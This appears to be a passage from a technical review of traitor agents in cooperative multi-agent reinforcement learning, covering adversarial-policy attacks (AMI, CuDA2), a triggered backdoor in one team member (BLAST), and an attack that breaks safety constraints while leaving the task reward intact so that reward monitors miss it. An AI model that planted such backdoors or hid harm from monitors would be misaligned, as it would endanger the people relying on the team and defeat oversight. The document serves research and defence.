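# Traitor agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: how an insider can degrade a team, and what defends against it

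## The insider threat in a team of trained agents

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent here is software that receives observations and picks actions. It might steer one drone in a swarm, time the lights at a junction or run a base station in a mobile network. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations so far to its next action. In a good team, each agent has learned to act on the assumption that the others will do their part.

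A traitor is a team member, hijacked or newly added, whose policy an attacker has chosen in order to lower the team's reward. It does its damage by acting in the shared environment, with the same kinds of action as its teammates, and doesn't tamper with their sensors, actions or rewards. Loyal agents are the members that still follow their trained policies, and a victim is a loyal agent whose results or decisions the traitor tries to worsen.

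### How a team learns to cooperate

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it by these ingredients:

- a set of $n$ agents, a set of states $s$, and a set of actions $a_i$ for each agent $i$;
- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$;
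- a single reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team;
- a set of private observations for each agent, with the probability of each observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

At every step, all the agents act simultaneously, each based on its own history $h_i$ of past observations and actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, and the objective is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return. No agent has its own reward, so this model cannot represent a team member with a different objective.

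Most methods follow a scheme called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use anything it likes, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After deployment each agent has only its own history. Three algorithms turn up again and again:

- VDN approximates the value of a joint action as the sum of one value per agent.
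- QMIX replaces the sum with a learned mixing function that never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can pick its own best action.
- MAPPO trains a separate policy for each agent with the help of a central critic, a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing.

A common test bed is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues introduced in a 2019 paper of the same name. It reduces the video game StarCraft II to single battles in which a separate agent controls each allied unit and the game's scripted AI runs the enemy army. Each agent sees within a radius of 9 and can move, stop or attack a particular enemy within a radius of 6. The team earns reward for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. The battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Map names give the armies, so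 "2s3z" means two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side.

Some of these rules matter a lot when a team has a traitor. The attack action only accepts enemies as targets, so a traitor can't shoot its own side. Agents see the positions and last actions of nearby allies, so a teammate's behavior is part of their input. They can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one, so a unit that wanders off and hides looks the same as a dead one. The units also have no explicit way to send messages during a battle, according to *SMACv2* (2022), the paper that introduced a later version of the benchmark.

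### What each kind of attack requires

Researchers have attacked these teams in several ways, which differ mainly in what the attacker has to get hold of.

| Attack | Must read | Must write or control | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation perturbation | Anything from a member's network weights down to nothing | The sensor data of one or more members, step after step | Mostly deployment |
| Overwriting actions | Enough to pick a harmful action; nothing, if random actions will do | The action output of one or more members | Deployment or training |
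| Reward poisoning | The rewards, and usually the learners' behaviour | The reward signal | Training |
| Traitor | Its own observations; usually more while it practises | Its own actions | Deployment, or training if the team is still learning |

*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes reward attacks as flipping the sign of the reward or replacing the reward function. These attacks hurt only a team that is still learning. Overwriting actions is much closer to treachery, because an attacker who overwrites every action of one member effectively controls that member, and the teammates cannot tell the difference.

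In an early landmark paper, *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a QMIX team on the 2s3z map by altering the observations of one of its Stalkers. They first trained a network to find the actions by that Stalker that would harm the team most over the whole battle. Then they altered its observations just enough for its own policy to choose those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. The alterations were modest, totaling about 8.3 on average across 96 input features that each range from −1 to 1. The access required was much more demanding, because the second step needed the Stalker's network weights and the ability to rewrite its inputs during play.

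A side experiment in the same work, in which Lin and colleagues controlled the Stalker's actions directly, is more informative about traitors. Over 500 games per method, the untouched team won 99.8% of games. It won 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random and none when the Stalker followed the learned worst-case policy. Average reward fell from 20 to 11.1 with random actions and to 9.4 with the worst-case policy. A single unit acting at random in a team of five therefore caused about 84% of the reward loss caused by the worst-case policy.

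That is a reason to be careful with headline figures. Part of the damage is withdrawal loss, the harm from losing one member's useful work. The rest is interference loss, the further harm a traitor does by obstructing or misleading the remaining members. Lin and colleagues' numbers don't separate the two cleanly, because a randomly moving Stalker can also get in the way and a win rate can't drop below zero. Still, clever sabotage can account for less of the damage than the fall from 98.9% to 0% suggests.

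Later attackers have needed far less knowledge. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies two attackers that never see the agents' weights, actions or rewards, or the training environment. The first, which can read and alter observations, trains a network to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's. It then searches for small alterations that make those predictions as inaccurate as possible, so that the agents' observations no longer agree. The second attacker reads no observations and adds a fixed pattern that shifts each agent's observation in a direction at right angles to the shifts applied to the others.

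Across 22 foraging, warehouse and StarCraft tasks, the attacker that reads observations often matched or beat attackers that first learned to imitate the agents' policies, sometimes with as few as 1,000 recorded steps. On two StarCraft maps, it nearly matched an attacker with full access to the policy. The blind attacker did well in the foraging and warehouse tasks but struggled to beat random noise on three of the six StarCraft maps.

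The attacks now require almost no knowledge, but they still require about the same write access as before. Both attackers inject data into the agents' sensors, in most of the tests into all of them, and Andam and colleagues explicitly set aside how anyone would get that ability. Adam Gleave, a researcher on this kind of attack, argued in an interview with AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, that someone with that much control over a robot's sensor has much easier ways of breaking the robot.

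### From opponents to teammates

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) let the attacker control only another player in the game. They took simulated robots that had practised against copies of their opponents for at least 680 million steps, froze their policies, and trained a new opponent against each one for 20 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. A policy trained to make other agents fail through ordinary actions in a shared environment is called an adversarial policy.

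As a control, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent's position by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. This raised the normal blocker's win rate to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of the time against the adversarial blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that won at least as often by tripping the runner up.

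They avoided cooperative games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable there. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player some minimum result whatever the opponent does, so if a supposedly strong player loses to an opponent that just lies on the floor, its training has left a weakness. Members of a team have no such guarantee. In the most cooperative foraging tasks that Andam and colleagues used, the agents can collect food only if all of them act on it simultaneously. If one member refuses, the team collects nothing, however well the others are trained. Some of the damage a traitor does therefore comes from the agents' dependence on each other rather than from flaws in their training.

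Training also teaches agents to rely on their teammates. SMAC units learn to focus fire, which means killing enemies one by one with joint attacks, so a unit that relies on three others to shoot is in trouble if one of them has left. Lin and colleagues point out that the network that estimates a team's total reward is also trained on the assumption that every agent takes its best action, so its estimates become inaccurate when one misbehaves.

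Team members' dependence on one another also causes some trouble for the attacker. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* that disrupting one victim affects the others in ways that are hard to predict. Making victims act strangely also isn't enough to make the team fail. The paper's attack uses a single hijacked member to try to steer the victims towards a joint failure.

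### How a traitor does harm

The simplest way for a traitor to hurt its team is to withhold its help. In the replays that Lin and colleagues watched, the controlled Stalker walked away at the start, hid until its side was nearly beaten, and then approached the enemy and died. A traitor can also physically obstruct its teammates. The traitors that Chen and colleagues trained bump into loyal units and break up their formation.

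A traitor can also do harm by being observed in misleading positions. Gleave and colleagues' fallen blocker is the clearest example, since it never touched its victim. The StarCraft traitors of Chen and colleagues appear to do something similar when they move back and forth at the edge of the victims' sight range. Finally, if the agents can communicate, a traitor can send false or confusing messages. Li and colleagues note that many mainstream algorithms assume no communication, so a traitor can't do this in much of the literature, including SMAC.

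One behaviour can serve several of these purposes. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw their Stalker lure teammates along as it left, which both deprived the team of a worker and misled the others.

### Why a frozen team is an easier target

A frozen team is one whose policies stay fixed while the traitor learns to exploit them. Gleave and colleagues argue that this setup is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then fix its weights. Freezing the team also makes the attacker's task much simpler.

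Let agent $k$ be the traitor, and write $\pi_{-k}$ for the fixed policies of all the others. Since those policies don't change, the traitor can treat its teammates as part of the environment. The probability that its action $a_k$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$ is

$$T_k(s' \mid s, a_k) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-k}} \pi_{-k}(\mathbf{a}_{-k} \mid \mathbf{h}_{-k})\; T\big(s, (a_k, \mathbf{a}_{-k}), s'\big),$$

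where $\mathbf{a}_{-k}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{-k}$ are the teammates' actions and histories. (Strictly, the state of this new problem has to include those histories. They grow by fixed rules, so this does no harm to the argument.) Give the traitor the reward $-R$, and maximising its own return is the same thing as minimising the team's.

This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one learner, which standard algorithms can work on. Gleave and colleagues formulated this reduction for two players. Lin and colleagues applied it to a team, and Chen and colleagues call their version, which allows several traitors, a Traitor Markov Decision Process.

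In theory, a lone traitor faces a much easier problem than the team did, because the team faced a Dec-POMDP and the traitor faces a single-agent problem. Amato gives the worst-case complexity of exact solutions as essentially doubly exponential for a Dec-POMDP, essentially exponential for a single agent with partial observations, and polynomial for a single agent that sees the full state. Nobody solves these problems exactly in practice, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' adversaries needing less than 3% of their victims' training steps.

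The reduction doesn't guarantee that training will find the worst-case traitor, the policy that lowers a given team's return the most. A better training run might find a more harmful policy, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the team's vulnerability.

Researchers usually call these attacks "black box" because the attacker doesn't see the victims' weights or activations, but the term understates the access it does have. Gleave and colleagues allowed unlimited access to the victim's actions. Li and colleagues' attacker trains in a simulator with the victims, where it receives the global state and a reward signal. During the actual attack, it has only its own observations. Without a simulator, a traitor would have to train on the live team, which in Gleave and colleagues' case would have meant failing visibly for 20 million steps.

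The labels are inconsistent between papers. Andam and colleagues' comparison of earlier work lists the traitors of Chen and colleagues as a white-box attack at training time, but Chen and colleagues present them as the practical alternative to white-box attacks and keep the victims' policies fixed throughout.

### Hijacked or added, frozen or learning

When a traitor is a hijacked team member, the team loses a worker and gains a saboteur at once, so the drop in performance combines withdrawal loss and interference loss. An added traitor joins a team that is already complete, so the withdrawal loss is zero by design. Chen and colleagues, for instance, add one to three traitors to teams of six or eight trained units, which still face the number of enemies they trained against. Even this design doesn't isolate interference loss perfectly, because the loyal units never trained with an extra unit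 on the field, and one that just stands still might unsettle them.

Both cases could plausibly occur outside the laboratory. An attacker might take over one robot in a swarm or, in an example from Li and colleagues, legitimately join a shared computing cluster as a worker.

The reduction above no longer holds if the loyal agents are still learning, because their policies shift in response to the traitor and so change its environment as it trains. The loyal agents may learn to work around the traitor, or they may learn bad habits from the experience it has corrupted, in which case the attack resembles poisoning.

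A team can also adapt within a single episode, without further training, if its policies track which member is likely to be a Byzantine agent, one that may behave arbitrarily and whose identity the others don't know. But the team updates these estimates by a fixed rule, so an attacker with a copy of the team in a simulator can train against them too.

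## Simulation and robot experiments with one hijacked team member

Li and colleagues attack a frozen team with a method they call adversarial minority influence (AMI), after the social psychology idea that a minority can sway a majority. They first posted the work in 2023, and tested the attack in twelve simulated tasks and then on real robots.

### How AMI trains the traitor

AMI adds a bonus to the traitor's ordinary reward. The bonus is high when the victims are likely to do what the attacker wants them to do next. Computing it takes two extra neural networks, which the attacker needs only during training.

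One of these networks, $p_\phi(a_i' \mid s, a_k, \mathbf{a}_{-k})$, predicts the victims' next actions. The attacker can't read the victims' policies, so it trains the network on play recorded in a simulator. The network estimates the probability that victim $i$ takes action $a_i'$ at the next step, given the current state $s$, the traitor's action $a_k$ and the victims' current actions $\mathbf{a}_{-k}$. The attacker can then work out what a victim would probably do next if the traitor moved right instead of left.

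The attacker then needs a number for the traitor's influence. A common choice in multi-agent learning is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the traitor's action reduces the uncertainty about the victim's next one. It is the difference between two entropies, where entropy is uncertainty measured in bits:

$$\text{mutual information} = \underbrace{H(a_i' \mid s, \mathbf{a}_{-k})}_{\text{marginal entropy}} - \underbrace{H(a_i' \mid s, a_k, \mathbf{a}_{-k})}_{\text{conditional entropy}}$$

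The marginal entropy is the uncertainty about the victim when we don't know what the traitor did, and the conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once we know.

Li and colleagues keep the marginal entropy and drop the conditional entropy. They argue that because the victims' policies are fixed while the traitor's can change, the easiest way for the traitor to make its actions informative about the victims is to go along with whatever the victims were about to do. This would increase mutual information without doing any harm.

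A toy example shows the drawback of this choice. Suppose the traitor moves left or right with equal chance, and a victim copies it 90% of the time. Overall, the victim goes left half the time and right half the time, so its marginal entropy is 1 bit. Given the traitor's move, the remaining entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469$ bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.531 bits.

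If the victim instead ignores the traitor and chooses its action by flipping a coin, the marginal entropy is still 1 bit, so the traitor gets the same score as before despite having no influence. Marginal entropy is the sum of mutual information and conditional entropy, so the score includes the victim's own randomness as well as the traitor's influence.

The table adds more cases. Its last column previews the measure that AMI finally uses. For an attacker that wants the victim to go left, the best possible score is 0 and the worst is −2.

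| Traitor | Victim | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Score for target "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, 50/50 | Copies it 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | −1 |
| Left or right, 50/50 | Flips a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always left | Copies it 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Always left | Flips a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Anything | Goes left 90% of the time regardless | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | −0.2 |

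Both entropy-based measures underrate a traitor that always moves left. The traitor is using its full influence, since the victim now goes left nine times out of ten. But the mutual information has dropped to zero, because an action that never varies carries no information, and the marginal entropy has fallen by half. A traitor rewarded on either measure therefore has a reason to stay unpredictable, even when sabotage requires repeating one action.

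### Giving the victims a target

The finished attack doesn't use the plain marginal entropy. Maximising it is the same as pulling the victim's predicted actions towards a uniform distribution, in which every action is equally likely. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a specific target action $a_i^\tau$ for each victim, which gives the influence term

$$I = \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a_k \sim \pi_k}\big[p_\phi(a_i' \mid s, \tilde a_k, \mathbf{a}_{-k})\big],\; a_i^\tau\Big).$$

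The expectation averages the prediction over the actions $\tilde a_k$ that the traitor's policy $\pi_k$ might take. For discrete actions, $d$ is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the target. For continuous actions, $d$ is the predicted probability density at the target.

A second reinforcement learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", picks a target for each victim based on the global state and everyone's current actions. It receives the same reward as the attacker. Li and colleagues intend the oracle to adapt to what the traitor can achieve, setting ambitious targets for victims that are easy to sway and modest ones for the rest.

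The traitor itself then learns to maximise

$$r + \lambda I,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary attack reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the influence term. With $\lambda = 0$, AMI reduces to the older attack of Gleave and colleagues. In each round of training, the attacker plays some episodes, updates the prediction network, then the oracle, and finally the traitor.

The target fixes much of the problem. In the table, the traitor that always moves left now scores higher (−0.2) than the one that wavers between moves (−1). When the victim moves at random, the traitor scores −1 whichever moves it chooses.

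But the term still measures how closely the victims' behaviour matches the target, not whether the traitor caused the match. A victim that would go left 90% of the time regardless of the traitor also scores −0.2. The attack therefore depends heavily on the oracle choosing targets that are both harmful and within the traitor's power to bring about.

It isn't obvious from the published equations how the oracle learns to do that. Its value function $Q(s, a^\tau, a_k)$ is supposed to estimate how good a target $a^\tau$ is. In the update rule, however, the target affects neither the reward nor the next state, so every target ends up with the same value. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the target acts only indirectly, through the bonus that later changes the traitor's policy, but the update rule doesn't include that change. They prove that repeated updates converge when there are finitely many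 states and actions, but not that the resulting values are higher for better targets. The oracle may still work in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Twelve simulated tasks

Li and colleagues trained the victims with MAPPO, froze them, and gave the attacker control of the first agent in each team. Six of the tasks were SMAC battles, in which the traitor was rewarded for losses on its own side and penalized for enemy losses. The other six came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark in which different agents control different joints of a simulated robot. The team tries to move the robot fast in one direction, and the traitor tries to slow it down.

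AMI was compared with four other attacks. Three were adversarial-policy methods from two-player games, including that of Gleave and colleagues. The fourth was a multi-agent observation attack, which Li and colleagues allowed to overwrite the hijacked agent's actions so that it had the same powers as AMI. All the methods shared code and network structure, and each ran with five random seeds.

AMI was the strongest attack in 10 of the 12 tasks. If the five methods had been equally good, each would have come top in about two or three, so this is very unlikely to be luck. Tuning may have helped AMI, though, because trying more settings gives a method more chances to come out ahead. Li and colleagues list three values of $\lambda$ for StarCraft and four for MuJoCo, but only single values for the settings specific to two of the rival methods.

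*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), a paper on defences, reports that the StarCraft benchmark SMAC becomes unsolvable once an adversary controls one of the agents, so its experiments give the defenders additional agents to compensate. If the same holds for Li and colleagues' StarCraft battles, the team would lose under any of the attacks, and the results also show only how badly it loses under each one.

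The MuJoCo experiments have a different limitation. In the HalfCheetah 6x1 task, six agents each control one joint of the same running body, so a traitor can ruin the gait by pushing at the wrong moment, without leading any teammate into a bad decision. The StarCraft battles are more useful as evidence that a traitor misleads its team.

### Late arrivals and scattered fire

Li and colleagues examined a battle between ten marines and eleven to see how the traitor harmed its team. They describe two patterns.

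One is delayed arrival, in which the traitor lures some of its teammates into turning back, splitting the team in two. The leading group meets the whole enemy army while the others are still out of range, and is killed. The enemy then concentrates its fire on the latecomers. Towards the end, the traitor walks up to the enemy and gets killed too.

The other is scattered fire, in which the victims spread their shots over many enemies instead of focusing them, so fewer enemies died and the rest kept shooting back.

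The oracle's targets fit these patterns to some extent. At the start of the battle, it encouraged two victims to go north while others headed straight east towards the enemy, and it later assigned different enemies to three victims. Its targets were sharper for the two victims that the traitor influenced more, and vaguer for one that was harder to sway. But it also encouraged a victim that was heading east to go west or stand still, and that victim apparently carried on east, since Li and colleagues discuss what would have happened "had it followed this target". The targets therefore show what the attack was pushing for, which was not always what the victims did.

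This is a close reading of play on a single map, and it does not count how often either pattern occurred. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises another objection, that the victims may fail simply because they have lost an ally.

### What happens when parts of AMI are missing

Li and colleagues ran their ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component at a time, on one StarCraft map and on HalfCheetah 6x1.

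- When they replaced the oracle's targets with the uniform distribution, the attack got weaker on both tasks.
- Putting the conditional entropy back into the bonus also weakened it on both tasks. On HalfCheetah, this version did worse than the older attack of Gleave and colleagues, which has no influence bonus at all.
- Ordinary mutual information as the bonus was often worse than no bonus, and became more harmful as its weight increased.
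- Changing the distance $d$ made little difference.
- The best weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 on the StarCraft map and 1 on HalfCheetah. Larger values did not reliably help, which Li and colleagues put down to unstable training and accumulating prediction errors.

One version fell below the older baseline, and Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the conditional entropy term trains the traitor to fit in with its victims. The result supports leaving the term out, but their explanation is less convincing. The formula holds the state and the victims' current actions fixed, and the traitor acts before a victim's next move. For the traitor's action to match that move without influencing it, both would have to depend on something outside the state, such as what each agent remembers.

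There are simpler explanations. Rewarding low conditional entropy rewards the traitor when its victims are predictable, and a well-trained team is probably quite predictable when nobody disturbs it. The term may therefore reward the traitor for leaving its teammates alone. Mutual information has the further flaw, shown in the toy example, of giving no reward to a traitor that commits to one course of action.

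The ablations also leave it unclear what the oracle contributes. They compare its targets with a uniform distribution, which doesn't specify any particular target. Random targets, changed at every step, would have been a better comparison because they would show whether the oracle had learned which targets do harm or whether any specific target would work as well.

### Later attacks through a single member

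*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The attacker retrains one member of an already trained team and leaves the others unchanged. That member plays normally until an enemy unit makes a specific sequence of moves near it over four or five steps. It then acts as a traitor for the next 20 or 40 steps. The attacker could be a participant who contributes an agent to the team or a contractor paid to train it.

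The bonus in BLAST borrows AMI's one-way view of influence but measures it differently. For each step of the attack period in training, the simulator runs twice from the same state, once with the agent's normal action and once with the malicious one. The bonus counts how many teammates then choose a different next action. This is a direct test of cause and effect. If the victims choose their actions deterministically, one that ignores the traitor scores zero, which is what the marginal entropy got wrong. (Victims that pick at random would still cause trouble, since two coin flips differ half the time.)

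A separate part of the bonus gives the traitor its harmful goal. Fang and colleagues searched recorded games for the moment with the lowest team reward, then rewarded the traitor for bringing its teammates' observations closer to what they had observed at that moment. This fixed target serves the same purpose as AMI's oracle.

Fang and colleagues tested BLAST on three SMAC maps against teams trained with three algorithms. The team's win rates fell as follows, from the clean team to the backdoored team after a trigger:

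| Map | Team size | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 95.6% → 3.1% | 96.8% → 4.6% | 97.5% → 18.4% |
| 3m | 3 | 97.4% → 0% | 98.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 13.2% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 95.1% → 4.3% | 95.9% → 1.9% | 97.9% → 16.7% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored teams still won between 90.8% and 95.5% of their games. The largest team did not resist the attack noticeably better than the others, even though only one of its eight members was hijacked. MAPPO teams were somewhat more resistant than the rest on every map, which matters when reading Li and colleagues' results because they attacked only MAPPO teams.

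One of the ablations bears directly on AMI's central claim that disturbing the victims isn't enough. Fang and colleagues measured success as the relative fall in the win rate of a VDN team. The attack achieved 16.4% with only the reward for changing teammates' next actions, 84.4% with only the failure target, which steered the traitor towards a known disaster, and 96.7% with both in equal parts. This supports having a target, but it makes the elaborate influence term look less important than its place in AMI's name suggests.

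Before the trigger, the team's actions matched those in a clean game. Afterwards, the backdoored unit left the main fight but stayed within sight of its teammates, and some of them moved to bad positions. The team stopped concentrating its fire, attacked less and moved around more. In another environment, where eight pursuers surround and catch evaders, the loyal agents' rewards fell during the attack and took some time to recover because the traitor had left some of them in the wrong places.

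Li and colleagues always hijacked the first agent, assuming an attacker can't choose its target. Other recent work suggests that they did not find the worst case. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied which members an attacker would pick if it could, in systems of 50 to 400 agents. Systems of that size have too many possible groups to test them all, so they used ordinary recorded play to estimate how much reward the team would lose under attack. The estimates correlated well with the results of actual attacks (0.97 in a battle game and 0.91 in a taxi simulation), and the groups they selected were the most harmful in 17 of 18 tasks.

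The effect of choosing traitors carefully varied between battles. In a battle with 144 agents, 18 randomly chosen traitors left the team with a reward of about 731, and 18 carefully chosen ones left it with 505. In a smaller battle with 8 traitors among 64 agents, the rewards were 298 and 282, a difference well within the variation between runs. Li, Mao and colleagues found that losing frontline fighters did more damage than losing agents in the middle of the crowd, even though those in the middle had more neighbours to influence. In a small team, experimenters can easily account for the choice of traitor by hijacking each agent in turn and averaging the results, as *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* does.

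*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that attacks on one agent at a time are too easy to counter, because the remaining agents can learn to compensate. Its attack hits one agent and then the teammates that come to help. The argument applies to teams that can train against the attack, which AMI's victims could not do.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also account for how loyal agents will respond to the attack. They choose harmful actions for a few compromised agents, assuming the loyal ones will respond as well as they can within a limited range. They then alter the compromised agents' observations so that those agents pick the harmful actions themselves. This requires a good deal of inside information but, unlike AMI, doesn't require direct control of an agent. The attack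 makes the team break its safety constraints more often while leaving its task reward nearly intact, so someone monitoring only the reward wouldn't notice. The attack rewards in the AMI and BLAST experiments don't measure this kind of damage.

### Tests on physical robots

Li and colleagues also tried AMI on ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots in an indoor arena. The robots started at scattered positions and had to gather in one place. Li and colleagues trained both the team and the traitor in simulation, then copied the policies to the robots without further training. They tested each attack method ten times.

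The traitor's goal was to maximise the distances between the robots. AMI's average reward was 5.43 higher than the best rival's, and its lead over every rival was statistically significant at the 5% level. Under the other attacks, the traitor drove off and the rest gathered as usual. Li and colleagues report that only AMI made one victim leave the group and gather with the traitor.

When the traitor leaves by itself, it separates 9 pairs of robots, namely itself and each of the others. When it takes one victim along, two robots are on one side and eight on the other, which makes 16 separated pairs. If the reward adds up the distances between pairs, luring away a single robot can increase it considerably, even though eight of the nine loyal robots still did their job.

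Ten trials are enough to show that a policy learned in simulation can draw a real robot off course by movement alone, despite imperfect motors and sensors. This makes the threat harder to dismiss as a quirk of video games. But ten trials are too few to establish how often it happens, and Li and colleagues provide a photograph of the final positions without reporting how many trials ended that way. An outcome that never occurs in ten trials could still have a true frequency of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level, so the other attacks' failure to lure any robots is weak evidence that they can't. The robots only had to gather in an empty arena, so the results also provide little evidence about robots that carry loads or avoid traffic.

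*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes a similar trial, again with ten e-puck2 robots that had to gather, in a two-metre by two-metre arena with trained adversaries among them. The undefended team failed outright, with several robots malfunctioning and not gathering. The paper attributes this to real-world uncertainties, since the same team had done better in simulation, so it is unclear how much of the failure the traitor caused. With four of the five defensive methods, the adversary still misled one or several robots.

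The physical tests from 2026 use other routes of attack. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), three robots build a shared 3D map by exchanging neural networks. A malicious robot tries to replace each message from one of them with a network trained on a doctored scene, with a 90% chance of success each time. Without protection, the loyal robots' map gained nonexistent objects and lost some real ones. The distance between its network weights and those of the attacker's version was 0.028, compared with 0.912 when there was no attack. This takeover was more complete than any in the gathering trials, but it relied on tampering with communication, which an insider that only moves around can't do.

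*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) uses real robots to repeat a simulated experiment on preventing a Byzantine takeover of a swarm that strangers can join. The setup was adapted to the available robots and their batteries. Bad robots are detected from the estimates they supply rather than how they move. Physical evidence on traitors that mislead teammates only through movement therefore still comes mainly from experiments in which small robots try to gather in a room.

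## Simulation experiments with traitors added to the team

Experiments that hijack one of a team's own units measure the damage from its interference together with the loss of its help. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding traitors to a StarCraft team that is already complete.

### The Traitor Markov Decision Process

Chen and colleagues' Traitor Markov Decision Process is the tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}_V, \mathcal{P}_T, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$, which keeps the usual states, actions, team reward and discount factor. $\mathcal{P}_V$ gives the probability that the victims choose each action, which follows directly from their frozen policy. $\mathcal{P}_T$ does the same for the traitors, whose policy $\pi_T$ is the only one that changes during training. The traitors' reward is $-R$, so the best traitor policy is

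$$\pi_T^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{K} -\gamma^n R(s_n, a_n)\Big].$$

Training one traitor is the single-learner problem described earlier. Two or three traitors have to learn to cooperate, so Chen and colleagues train them with the same multi-agent algorithm used for the victims. The formal definition leaves out this need for cooperation, as well as the fact that each unit sees only part of the battlefield.

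A traitor could in principle learn everything it needs from $-R$, but learning is slow because its actions affect the team's reward indirectly. In these battles, that reward is the damage the team does to the enemy. Suppose the traitor bumps a marine out of line at step 5. The marine reaches the fight late and never fires the shot it would have fired at step 12, so the traitor's reward at step 12 is slightly higher. By then, five other marines and six enemies have been shooting at each other, and the variation this causes hides the small difference. The frozen team also wins nearly every battle at the start of training, so most of what an untrained traitor tries leads to much the same outcome.

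Not helping is much easier to learn than actively hindering the team, because a traitor that holds its fire is rewarded immediately. This is probably why the traitors that Chen and colleagues trained on the plain negative reward ran away. But running away does little harm to a team that already had all the members it needed.

### A bonus for unusual positions

Chen and colleagues' method, CuDA2 (short for "curiosity-driven adversarial attack"), gives the traitors a second reward based on how unusual the victims' positions are. The idea is that a frozen policy is most likely to fail in situations that did not occur in training.

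The measure of unusualness is random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns the victims' x and y coordinates into a list of 64 numbers. The second network learns to predict those numbers. It does well on arrangements similar to the ones it has practised on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its squared error works as a novelty score:

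$$\Phi(s) = \big\|\hat f(s;\theta) - f(s)\big\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the fixed network and $\hat f$ is the predictor, whose weights are $\theta$. Chen and colleagues left out the units' health and shields because these fall in every battle, whatever the traitors do.

The predictor was first trained on battles in which the traitors moved at random. Positions that random jostling produces therefore score low, and a traitor has to displace the victims in some other way to get a high score. The predictor keeps learning while the traitors train, so a trick becomes less novel as they repeat it.

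Unusual positions aren't necessarily bad ones, though. A traitor that earned $\Phi$ directly could spend the battle pushing marines into unusual positions and collect its bonus even if the marines won. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise gets stuck watching a screen of flashing random images.

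### Why the bonuses cancel

To avoid this, CuDA2 rewards changes in the novelty score. The technique is called potential-based reward shaping, and the score serves as the "potential". For the move from step $n$ to step $n+1$, the bonus is

$$F_n = \gamma\Phi_{n+1} - \Phi_n.$$

A traitor gains when the victims' arrangement becomes markedly stranger and loses when it goes back to normal. Over a whole battle, the discounted bonuses add up to

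$$\sum_{n=0}^{K}\gamma^n\big(\gamma\Phi_{n+1} - \Phi_n\big) = (\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + \dots + (\gamma^{K+1}\Phi_{K+1} - \gamma^K\Phi_K).$$

Every potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is $\gamma^{K+1}\Phi_{K+1} - \Phi_0$. CuDA2 sets the potential at the end of the battle to zero, which leaves $-\Phi_0$.

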